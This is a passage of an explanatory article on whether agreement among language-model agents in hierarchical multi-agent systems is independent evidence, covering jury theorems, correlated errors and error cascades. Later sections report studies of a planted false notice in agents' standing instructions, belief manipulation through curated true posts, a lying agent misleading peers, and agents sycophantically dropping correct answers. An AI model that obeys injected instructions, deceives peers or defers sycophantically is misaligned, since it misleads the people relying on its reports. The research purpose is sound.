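# Independence of agreement among language-model agents when reports are summarised and aggregated

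## When does agreement among agents count as evidence?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task in steps and can use tools such as a web search or a code editor. A multi-agent system divides one job among several such agents. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which several agents work side by side on parts of the job and a higher-level agent writes the final answer from their reports. If nine reports agree, how much that agreement counts as evidence depends on whether they rest on nine separate pieces of evidence or all repeat the same one.

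### A small hierarchy

Larger systems add a layer of branch leads between the workers and the chief. Each worker does part of a task, or repeats the task, and reports the result to a branch lead. The branch lead collects reports from several workers and passes a summary, a verdict or a count to the chief. The chief, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, turns what it receives into the final answer. The aggregation rule is the procedure it uses to do this, such as a majority vote or a synthesis written by a model.

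Suppose a newspaper uses a hierarchy of this kind to check a claim that new bus lanes in a city cut journey times by a fifth. Nine workers search the web, and each returns a verdict of true or false with a few sentences of reasons. Three branch leads take three workers each, and each lead writes to the chief that all of its workers found the claim true. The chief would receive the same three messages even if all nine workers had read news stories that retold one press release, in which the transport department had compared a week in the school holidays with a week in term.

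Developers build three-level systems. LangChain's *Hierarchical Agent Teams*, a programming tutorial, builds a research assistant with a top-level supervisor, mid-level supervisors and workers. *InfiAgent* (2026) describes a tree in which one orchestrator calls specialist agents, which call other agents for single steps such as a web search. The fullest account of such a system in use is Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, which explains how researchers at Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, ran one for a week to write a web browser. A root planner was responsible for the whole project and assigned parts of it to subplanners, which could divide their parts further. Each worker took a single task, did not communicate with other workers, and finished by sending the planner above it one handoff note covering what it did, its concerns and its findings.

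That is the company's own description, and the product was code. Compiling or running code reveals many of its faults. A verdict on bus lanes can't be tested that way, so the chief relies more on agreement. Some research systems also have no middle layer. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), subagents return condensed reports with citations straight to the main agent and cannot delegate further.

### Independence given the true answer

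In everyday speech, independent workers are workers who did not confer. For evidence the word has a statistical sense. Reports are independent if, given the true answer, one being wrong makes another no likelier to be wrong. With X for the true answer and V₁ and V₂ for two verdicts, the condition is

P(V₁, V₂ | X) = P(V₁ | X) × P(V₂ | X).

The words "given the true answer" matter because two competent workers will often agree simply by both being right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, compare the true answer to flu and the verdicts to its symptoms. A sore throat makes a fever more likely because it makes flu more likely. But among people known to have flu, a sore throat is no further evidence of a fever, at least in their simple model.

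In practical terms, the two reports are not independent if learning that the bus claim is false, and that the first worker wrongly called it true, gives an outsider more reason to expect an error from the second worker.

Running agents separately does not ensure that their judgements are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent whenever no voter influences another. Voters who heard the same lying witness will tend to err together, even in a secret ballot. Separate runs of one model can also err together. In one procedure from *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a single model judges a claim five times from the same passages, in a different order each time, and the majority verdict is used. The five runs show how much the order of the passages affects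 the model's verdict, but they add no new passages.

Changing agents' roles or wording also does little by itself to make their agreement independent. The panel in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) consists of a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, but all three are the same model given the same claim and the same evidence. Their rationales will differ because their instructions differ. Similar reports can also be mistaken for dependent ones. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, points out that independent evidence can produce nearly identical reports. For example, two workers who time the buses on different days may well write the same sentence.

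Using different models is a more serious attempt at independence because it changes what interprets the material. But the Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that models from different developers can have the same blind spots if the developers used similar data and techniques. Another option is to vary what each agent sees. The Decoder reports that Cursor tried giving one reviewer a worker's full transcript, another only the output and a third only the codebase. All three judged the same work, but a misleading remark in the transcript could directly reach only the first reviewer.

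### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers and rests on two conditions:

- Competence: each voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.
- Independence: given the true answer, the votes are independent of one another.

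If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. Each vote is like a toss of a coin biased towards the truth, and with more tosses, bad luck is less likely to outweigh the bias. When p is 0.7, one voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three 78%, in a group of nine 90% and in a group of 25 about 98%.

If the voters were not competent, with p at 0.4 for example, adding more independent voters would make the majority increasingly likely to be wrong. Without independence there is no single result, because the majority's accuracy depends on how the voters' errors are correlated. In the extreme case where eight of the nine workers merely repeat the ninth, the majority is right as often as that worker, which is 70% of the time.

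### Two reports that agree

The same point applies to how strongly the chief should believe a claim after reading the reports. Bara works through the smallest case, in which the claim has a prior probability of 1/2 and each worker is right with probability 0.7. One report that the claim is true therefore raises its probability to 0.70.

Then a second report arrives and agrees with the first. If the two are independent, both will call a true claim true with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both will call a false claim true with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true is

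0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845.

If the second report is a copy of the first, it agrees whether or not the first is correct. The two possibilities then have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so the chief's confidence is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.70, the same as after one report. The chief reads the same two messages whether the second report is copied or independent.

Most real cases probably fall somewhere between these two. If the second worker copies the first half of the time and otherwise checks for itself, the same calculation gives about 0.75. The gap widens quickly as reports accumulate. Nine independent reports in favour, each 70% accurate, would justify a probability of about 0.9995, while one report and eight copies still justify only 0.70. A chief that assumes independence in the second case will estimate its chance of error at about one in two thousand, when it is three in ten.

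People also make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. Bara cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2019) in which participants systematically double-counted information from a common source.

### Where the dependence comes from

Shared training is one reason agents can make the same mistake without communicating. If nine workers run on one model that tends to read "up to a fifth" as "a fifth", all nine can make that mistake, and asking the same model for a second opinion is a poor way to find it.

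Common evidence is the cause in the bus example. Bara gives a version from finance in which three analysts all predict that a firm will default. In one case, the first has examined the firm's audited accounts, the second has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other case, the three write different and detailed arguments but take all their facts from the same credit-rating report. An evidence root is an original observation, document or dataset from which reports descend. The analysts have three roots in the first case and one in the second, although they cast three votes in both.

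Agents also become dependent by exchanging messages. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, three agents reason separately in the first round, then see one another's arguments in the second and may revise their verdicts. This may well improve the answer, since an argument can expose an error or bring up a passage that another agent missed. But a unanimous second round is weaker confirmation than a unanimous first round would have been, because some agents may have been swayed by the others.

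In a hierarchy of agents, the system itself can make the agents' reports dependent. Bara notes that an orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, may send one source to several agents or feed one agent's output to the next, and the system may later count the resulting agreement as corroboration. Because model calls cost very little, this duplication is easier to miss than it would be at a newspaper that paid nine reporters to cover the same press conference.

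### Jurors who all see the same evidence

Condorcet's theorem has the odd consequence that a large enough jury is almost never wrong. Dietrich and List consider a case in which the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror examines the same hair, so adding jurors adds no new evidence. The theorem would apply if each juror had found a separate clue. In a courtroom, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes, so the votes are informative about the truth only through the evidence.

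Shared evidence breaks Condorcet's independence condition even if the jurors never speak to each other. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". The observer will conclude that the evidence is badly misleading, and will expect the eleventh juror to vote wrongly too.

Dietrich and List therefore replace the independence and competence conditions. In their model, votes are independent given the evidence, and a juror is competent if they are more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. They prove that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors reduces the effect of individual misreadings, but not the chance that the evidence itself is misleading.

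In the bus example, suppose the available documents support the right answer in 90% of cases, and each worker reads them correctly with probability 0.8. A single worker is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The second term covers cases where the documents are misleading and the worker misreads them. The table compares a majority vote among these workers with one among equally accurate workers who each have separate evidence.

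| Workers | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.90 |

With three workers the difference is very small. By 25, the workers with the same documents have learned all they can from them. If the claim was as likely true as false to begin with, even a unanimous verdict from any number of these workers justifies a probability of at most 0.90, so a newspaper that requires 0.95 could never print the claim based on their verdict. Dietrich and List similarly argue that when the evidence is too weak to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, even a unanimous jury of ten million cannot establish it.

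The original theorem requires workers to be usually right and their votes to be independent, and both conditions must hold over the same cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holding the evidence fixed makes the votes independent but undermines the workers' competence. Workers who are usually right about claims in general will usually be wrong about claims where the documents mislead, and the theorem would have to hold for those claims too. Competence is plausible only over a broad mix of cases, which is too broad for independence to be plausible.

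How far the result applies to a hierarchy depends on what its workers read. It applies almost unchanged when they all receive the same packet of passages, as in the fact-checking procedure with five runs. Workers that run their own searches may find separate sources, which would raise the ceiling, but nine searches about the same bus lanes could easily return the same few pages.

The model also optimistically assumes that the workers' misreadings are unrelated, which is why the right-hand column rises from 0.74 to 0.90. Nine copies of one language model may misread the same page in the same way, and the more often they do, the less the majority improves on a single worker.

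## How often do language models make the same mistake?

To find out how often language models err together, researchers give many models the same questions, with known answers, and compare their mistakes.

### Two measures of shared error

Since accurate models often agree by being right, researchers do not rely on overall agreement and use one of two other measures.

One measure is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. The other is the correlation between the two models' errors, with each wrong answer scored as 1 and each right answer as 0. A correlation of 0 means that the models are wrong together only as often as they would be by chance, and a correlation of 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same questions.

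Suppose two workers each have an error rate p, and their errors have a correlation r. If one of them is wrong about a claim, the probability that the other is wrong too is

p + r × (1 − p).

If two workers are each wrong 30% of the time, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is 30% if the correlation between their errors is 0, and 57% if it is 0.39, which is about the level in one of the panels described below.

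The first measure does not show how often two models fail on the same question, and the second does not show which wrong answer they give. On a true-or-false question such as the bus claim, two workers who are both wrong always agree, so only the second measure is useful.

### Hundreds of models on the same questions

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced 13% and 33% agreement.

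Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract even models that had nothing in common. But a tempting wrong answer is a shared cause of error, and it will still mislead a chief that counts votes.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their ratings tended to differ from the researchers' own hand labels in the same direction. This evidence is weaker, because fit is partly a matter of opinion and the models' shared disagreement with the labels may have been reasonable.

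More accurate language models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, two language models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 14 percentage points more often than an average pair. Coming from the same company adds 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points and a shared company adds about 7.

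Shared errors also make one model a less reliable check on another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Each marking model therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

### The effective number of votes

A correlation of 0.39 is hard to interpret on its own. A formula from survey sampling converts it into a number of independent votes. If k votes each have variance σ² and the average correlation between them is r, the variance of their mean is

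(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The mean of n independent votes has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With a correlation of 0, nine votes count as nine, and with a correlation of 1 they count as one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers. Researchers call such models judges when their job is to assess a text or an answer. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

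9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18 votes.

More judges of the same kind would barely help, because five already provided 1.96 and the formula's value can never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. Kohli estimates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Differences in question difficulty explained little of this dependence. Kohli simulated judges that had the real judges' error rates on easy, medium and hard pairs but made their errors independently. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, against 72% for the real one. The many ambiguous pairs are a larger concern, because a judge could be marked wrong for a reading that a third of the human labellers shared. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the labellers agreed, the panel was still worth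 only 2.67 votes.

Kohli also estimates that panels of human labellers provide four to six effective votes. That comparison deserves less weight because the panels are simulated, with labels drawn at random from the pool for each pair. The simulation doesn't track individual labellers across pairs, so it can't show whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Other panels give broadly similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, which of two responses was better. These ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had seven models check whether product descriptions supported statements about the product, such as its colour. Each model used three prompts, and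 the resulting 21 configurations had a correlation of 0.36, equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes on sentence tasks of the kind Kohli used.

### What the effective number leaves out

A group of models can have a higher effective number than another group and still be less accurate. On a set of 400 comparisons, the ten small judges in Hossain and colleagues had an effective number of 3.75 votes, and their majority was right 60% of the time, with ties counted as errors. Three leading models from different companies had an effective number of only 1.41 votes, but their majority was right 93% of the time.

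The formula also treats every pair of workers as equally correlated. Two groups can have the same average correlation and behave very differently. Take nine workers that are each right 70% of the time and have an average correlation of 0.25, so that they are worth three votes. This can come about in at least two ways:

- The three workers under each branch lead always give the same verdict, and the three branches are independent of one another.
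- All nine workers are independent on three-quarters of claims. On the rest, something they have in common makes them all give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time.

The majority is right more often in the second group than in the first (85% of the time against 78%), but a unanimous verdict is right less often (73% against 93%). Most unanimous verdicts in the second group come from the claims on which the nine did not answer independently.

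Hossain and colleagues found that in practice too, when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, majority decisions can become less reliable even as the average correlation falls.

The number also depends on what counts as an error. The figures above treat every answer as right or wrong. Li and colleagues also compared the panel's spread of answers with the spread among human labellers, and by that standard the same 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.75 people. A third measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from the human answers were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. The estimate of about two votes therefore applies to right-or-wrong verdicts on particular tasks, and would need to be measured again for research reports or code reviews.

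### Do different model families help?

The workers in a hierarchy could use models from different families (groups of related models from one developer). The evidence suggests this makes shared mistakes somewhat less common, though by less than one might hope.

In Kohli's panel, the two pairs of judges from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. But the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family cut the panel from nine judges to seven and reduced its equivalent number of independent votes from 2.18 to 1.93. The smaller panel size alone would have reduced that number to about 2.09. The rest of the drop came from higher correlation among the remaining judges, since the best judges tended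 to fail on the same hard items.

Scarinci and colleagues found a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. However, their pairs within a family were the same model with different prompts, so this mainly shows that changing the model reduces the correlation more than rewording the prompt does. Three judges from three families were right 91.8% of the time on average, modestly more than the 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Kohli's changes to the prompt did no better at reducing the correlation between the judges' errors, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

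The models in the largest comparison and in Kohli's panel are no longer the strongest available, but newer models still make many of the same mistakes as each other. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right on 91 to 93% of the comparisons, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, at that correlation the second is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, so checking one model with another company's model would miss most of its errors.

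Mixing strong and weak models was the most effective kind of diversity in that experiment. Pairs of one leading model and one small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from the equivalent of 1.88 independent votes to 3.83. But because the small judges also made more errors, the panel's majority was right on only 91.5% of the comparisons, below the 93.3% of the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the leading models had less of an advantage, and the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0% for those three.

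Choosing a panel's judges deliberately may work better than mixing brands. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, while the judges they displaced were all in the top six. The panel's accuracy still rose because the removed judges had largely duplicated others, but the gain was small, between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. Finding such swaps requires questions with trusted answers.

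### Does a majority beat its best member?

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

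Some of the hardest questions were unfair. For instance, a few referred to a document the models had not received, and one depended on a ruling issued after their training. Such questions would also cause errors among workers in a real hierarchy if they all lacked the same document.

The majority beat 11 of the 15 models. To do better, a user would have had to know in advance which four were stronger. The researchers identified the best one from its score on these same questions. Similarly, Kohli's majority scored 72.0% on the main task, barely above its best member but well above the members' average of 67.5%. A majority vote can therefore be a sensible choice when nobody knows which worker is best.

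The majority vote of the Amazon panel's 21 configurations scored 95.2%, higher than even the best single configuration, which scored 92.1%. The table compares this result with the others.

| Panel and task | Effective votes | Majority right | Best member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
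| Kohli, choice between two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, choice between two responses | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | not given | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product statements | about 2.6 | 95.2% | 92.1% |

Scarinci and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the Amazon result. A language model had generated each product description along with a label, and whenever the panel's majority agreed with that label, the label became the reference answer without further review. This happened for 88.9% of products, and any judge that disagreed with the majority on those products was wrong by definition.

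An expert later checked 400 of these cases and overturned 12, all of which had divided the judges. Scaled up to the whole dataset, the majority was wrongly counted as correct on about 2% of products. Correcting for this would lower the majority's score to about 93%, and could raise the best single judge's score if that judge had dissented correctly on some of those products. The panel's three-point lead could shrink or disappear. The expert found no errors in 100 unanimous cases, compared with 9.1% in Kohli's panel. Whether a product description mentions a colour is usually a clearer question than whether one sentence implies another, and unanimity probably deserves more trust when the question is clear.

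### When workers see one another's answers

In the experiments so far, no judge saw another's verdict. Other experiments let agents exchange answers before the group settles on one.

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of seven agents on 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence score. In a star layout, six agents reported to a central one. In another layout, four agents reported through two intermediate agents to a root, like workers reporting through branch leads to a chief. In the remaining layouts, each agent exchanged verdicts with two to six neighbours for up to ten rounds.

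A formula helped determine how far each agent followed the others. It combined the agent's own verdict with its neighbours' verdicts, weighted by confidence, and a parameter set how much the agent's own verdict counted. At the setting that usually worked best, if all the agents were equally confident, the central agent in the star network kept its own verdict unless at least five of the six others disagreed.

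When every agent used GPT-4o, the star layout was right on 77% of claims if the formula counted only the central agent's own verdict, 82% at the best setting, and 69% if it ignored that verdict. Giving some weight to peers therefore helped, but deferring to them completely was worse than ignoring them. The three-level layout followed the same pattern, with a best result of 78%. Gaps of a few points may be noise, because Han and colleagues report standard errors as high as 0.09.

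When the agents talked to each other, more contact led to faster agreement. At the best setting, GPT-4o groups in which each agent had two neighbours took 5.1 rounds to become unanimous and were right on 79% of claims. Groups in which everyone heard everyone took 3.4 rounds and were right on 85%. But closer contact and greater deference also made groups settle on a wrong verdict with high confidence more often. Groups' verdicts can therefore become more accurate on average while unanimity becomes a less reliable sign that they are right.

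The most relevant result for a chief is that, in hierarchies with a different model in each branch, the root agreed more often with the branch that shared its model. This held in all six combinations tested. In one hierarchy, the root and the left branch ran GPT-3.5 and the right branch ran the stronger GPT-4o. The right branch was more accurate, at 77% against 73%, but the root's verdict matched the left branch 81% of the time and the right branch only 69%.

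Han and colleagues interpret the root's more frequent agreement with copies of itself as a bias towards reasoning that resembles its own. Correlated errors could produce the same pattern without any such bias, since even a root that ignored its reports would agree more often with copies of itself. Either way, a root's agreement with a branch that runs the same model only weakly confirms the branch's report. The experiment used older models so that the claims would be newer than their training data. The agents could not search for evidence.

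Debate among identical agents can be worse than no contact at all. *The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna, compared debate with having each agent review its own answer alone. Teams of ten copies of one small model debated difficult mathematics and general-knowledge questions for three rounds. Agents adopted the majority's answer in up to 85.5% of cases, and their peers' arguments unsettled up to 70% of initially correct answers. Debate was no more accurate than solitary review and used 2 to 3.5 times as much text.

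Mixing stronger and weaker models doesn't reliably prevent shared mistakes. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025) reports debates in which accuracy fell over time even though the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Agents often gave up correct answers after reading a peer's flawed reasoning, and tended to agree with it rather than challenge it.

One suspected cause is training on human ratings, which can teach a model to please whoever it is talking to. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that pressure from other agents turned 44 to 98% of correct answers into wrong ones in some conditions, depending on how strong the apparent consensus was and how the messages were presented. Models showed the same pattern before being trained on human ratings, and the training partly reduced it. Developers therefore can't expect to remove the problem just by changing that training.

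In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li describe agents that stubbornly keep their earlier answers as well as agents that uncritically adopt a peer's answer. They propose making the responses anonymous. This might reduce deference to a particular peer, but an agent that can count the answers can still follow the majority.

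## How does one source come to look like several?

Agents that run on different models and never debate can still agree because they all drew on the same source. A hierarchy makes this hard to notice because each layer rewrites what it receives, and any mention of the shared source may be gone by the time the chief reads the text.

### One press release, step by step

Suppose that the bus lanes in fact made no difference to journey times, and that the only measurement is the one in the transport department's press release, which compared a holiday week with a week in term. The false claim could reach the chief like this:

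1. A local newspaper, a transport blog and a cycling charity write up the release. None of them times any buses, and only the newspaper mentions the release.
2. Seven of the nine workers each find one of these three pages and report that the claim is true.
3. The eighth worker finds nothing useful. Its branch lead shows it another worker's report as background, and it also answers "true".
4. The ninth worker finds the press release and describes it as official confirmation of the news coverage.
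5. Each branch lead condenses its three reports into a short message. One mentions "several independent outlets", another "press and official sources", and the third gives only the verdict.
6. The chief reads three differently worded messages from branches that had no contact with one another. All three support the claim.

One measurement has become nine reports and three branch verdicts, even though no agent lied. The agents described their findings accurately, except for the word "independent".

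A shared source can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, built social-media feeds out of true posts that together hinted at a rumour without stating it. One feed placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and agents concluded that he was the first victim. Five agents read each feed separately. A majority vote of the five still accepted the rumour more than half the time, and so did another agent that reviewed their reports alongside the feed. When agents fill the same gap in a source in the same way, their agreement is no evidence that what they added is true.

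### How a claim passes between agents

The eighth worker had no page of its own and took the claim from another worker's report. When agents keep picking up a false claim from one another in this way, researchers call it an error cascade. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu et al., 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a claim if its output states the claim or reaches a conclusion that would fail without it. This includes paraphrases but excludes messages that mention the claim only to reject it.

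Their model of the spread works in rounds. If an agent reads messages from k agents that have adopted the claim, and each has a probability b of passing it on, the agent adopts it in that round with probability

1 − (1 − b)^k.

For groups in which every agent reads every other, b was estimated at 0.37 from the spread of a meaningless codeword. At that value, one colleague's message has a 37% chance of passing the claim on, and messages from three colleagues have a 75% chance. The formula does not account for where the colleagues got the claim, so it gives the same 75% whether all three copied it from one page or each checked it.

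The model also lets agents drop the claim, with probability d per round. An error that starts small should then grow if b × ρ is greater than d, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. This threshold is of little use for a hierarchy in which reports only travel upwards, because ρ is zero when there are no loops. A claim can still travel from the bottom of such a hierarchy to the top, as it did in the chain-shaped teams that Xie and colleagues tested.

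Those tests used teams of three or four agents, built with six common frameworks. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions. In five frameworks every agent relied on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not stop the notice from spreading.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks in which a supervisor coordinates the workers, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent. An error planted in a worker reached an average of 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A branch lead acts as the supervisor within its branch, so an error in the task it hands out is far more dangerous than an error by a single worker. The lower figures are less reassuring in the bus example, because the same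 false claim enters through several workers' searches at once.

The use of standing instructions probably also contributed to the near-total spread, since models tend to obey them. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim into ordinary messages, it seldom reached the final product in most settings.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, followed a single false statement through a discussion. Groups of five agents had to work out where an object was after several moves. Each agent had seen only some of the moves, and two had seen the last one. When everyone was honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5% of 360 runs. When one of the two witnesses lied, the share fell to 14.2%, even though the other witness still told the truth. Both figures exclude the vote of the agent assigned the liar's role.

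By the last of three rounds, 71% of statements from the three agents that had not seen the object's final location endorsed the lie, and 25% endorsed the honest account. Yan and colleagues also measured how far each account was from its original testimony. A statement that cites the testimony is one step away, and a statement that cites that statement is two. Among agents that relied on only one of the two accounts, the honest account was on average 1.3 steps from its origin by the last round and the lie 2.7, so agents that relied on the lie were mostly citing one another.

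The remaining agents, all honest, kept the false claim going after the liar left. In groups running GPT-5.5, a majority found the right place in 93 of 120 runs when the would-be liar left before the discussion without giving any testimony, but in only 37 when it told its lie and then left.

The lie did have an advantage, because every version of it made the false location the more recent one. An agent could accept the honest witness's account and still believe that the object had since moved again. An error that openly contradicted other testimony might spread less.

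Yan and colleagues also showed the finished discussions to three other agents that had seen none of the moves, which is roughly a chief's position. These readers were more cautious than the participants, reaching a majority for the false location in 18 runs, compared with 51. But they did no better at finding the true location, with 32 runs compared with the participants' 31.

An agent is also more likely to accept another agent's mistake if it might have made the same one itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports more than ten million trials in which twelve models received suggested answers to questions. A wrong suggestion was more persuasive if the model had already considered that answer likely. If nine workers run on the same model, a misreading by one will therefore tend to look plausible to the other eight.

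Being able to spot a mistake did not reliably stop the models from repeating it either. Kawada and Kellis found that, on logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it went on to use that answer 93 to 100% of the time. A branch lead may similarly pass on a claim whose flaw it would find if asked to check it.

### When another report adds nothing

After a cascade, the chief may hold many reports that all descend from one statement. Bara gives an exact criterion for when one more is worthless as evidence. Let X be the truth, R the reports that the chief already holds, and Z a new report. The new report adds no information if

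I(X; Z | R) = 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning Z reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows R. It is zero exactly when reading Z never changes the probabilities that R alone would justify. Bara calls a report Z with this property an "epistemic Sybil extension", after the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant pretends to be several.

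The definition does not depend on who wrote the report or how it is worded. A translation may add nothing, as may a long new argument built on facts the chief already has. Whether a report adds anything depends on what is in R. The transport blog's retelling adds nothing if the chief has the full press release, but if the chief has only the blog's version, the release may well add something, such as the dates of the two weeks, which would reveal the flaw in the comparison.

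Language models complicate this because they can draw on information outside the text they are given. A worker asked only to paraphrase the release might add a warning based on when the city's school holidays fall. Bara therefore points out that even a paraphrase can carry new information, unless we assume the model has no other relevant information.

Bara combines the definition with a limit on what any group of reports can contain. If reports Y₁ to Yₘ come only from a source E, then

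I(X; Y₁, …, Yₘ) ≤ I(X; E).

Together, the reports cannot contain more information about the truth than the source does, because processing can lose information about something but cannot create it. This is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Bara calls it the no-minting principle, since writing more reports doesn't create new evidence.

In the earlier example, the workers all read the same documents, which supported the right answer in 90% of cases. If the claim is as likely true as false beforehand, the documents contain 0.53 bits of information about it, where one bit would settle the question. A single worker's report, right 74% of the time, contains 0.17 bits. More workers can recover more of what is in the documents, but neither they nor a branch lead who works only from their reports can recover more than 0.53 bits.

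The gap between 0.17 and 0.53 also shows why it would be wrong to count all reports from one source as a single report, since a second reader may catch what the first missed.

### How much several readers of one source are worth

To find out how much the extra readers add, Bara uses a model in which workers report a number, such as the percentage by which journey times fell. The source's figure differs from the truth by a random error with variance s, and each worker's report differs from the source's figure by a reading error with variance n. For now, suppose the workers' reading errors are unrelated.

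Averaging m reports reduces the reading errors, because some are too high and others too low. The source's error is the same in every report, so averaging leaves it untouched. The average therefore has an error variance of s + n/m. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is

1 / (s + n/m) = m / (n + m × s).

If s = n = 1, one report has a precision of 1/2. Four reports from the same source have a precision of 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8, so together they are worth 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 independent reports. The effective-number formula gives the same answer with a correlation of 0.5. As m grows, the precision approaches 1/s = 1, so reports from this source can never be worth more than two independent ones. Two workers with separate sources would match that limit.

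The value of another reader depends on where the errors come from. If the source is accurate but hard to read, n is large compared with s and extra readers help a good deal. If the source is easy to read, n is close to zero, the reports are practically copies, and it would be better to look for another source. A more capable model misreads less, so its first report is better and repeated reports add less.

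The same arithmetic applies in a hierarchy, where a chief can overestimate the precision of the reports passed up to it. Suppose nine workers share the source, and each of three branch leads passes up the average of three reports. Each average has a variance of 1 + 1/3. If the chief treats the three averages as independent, it will calculate their combined precision as 3 / (4/3) = 2.25, equivalent to 4.5 independent reports. The true precision is 9 / (1 + 9) = 0.9, equivalent to 1.8 independent reports.

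So far the reading errors have been unrelated, which is unrealistic when all the workers run on one model. If the correlation between any two reading errors is g, the variance of the average becomes

s + g × n + (1 − g) × n/m.

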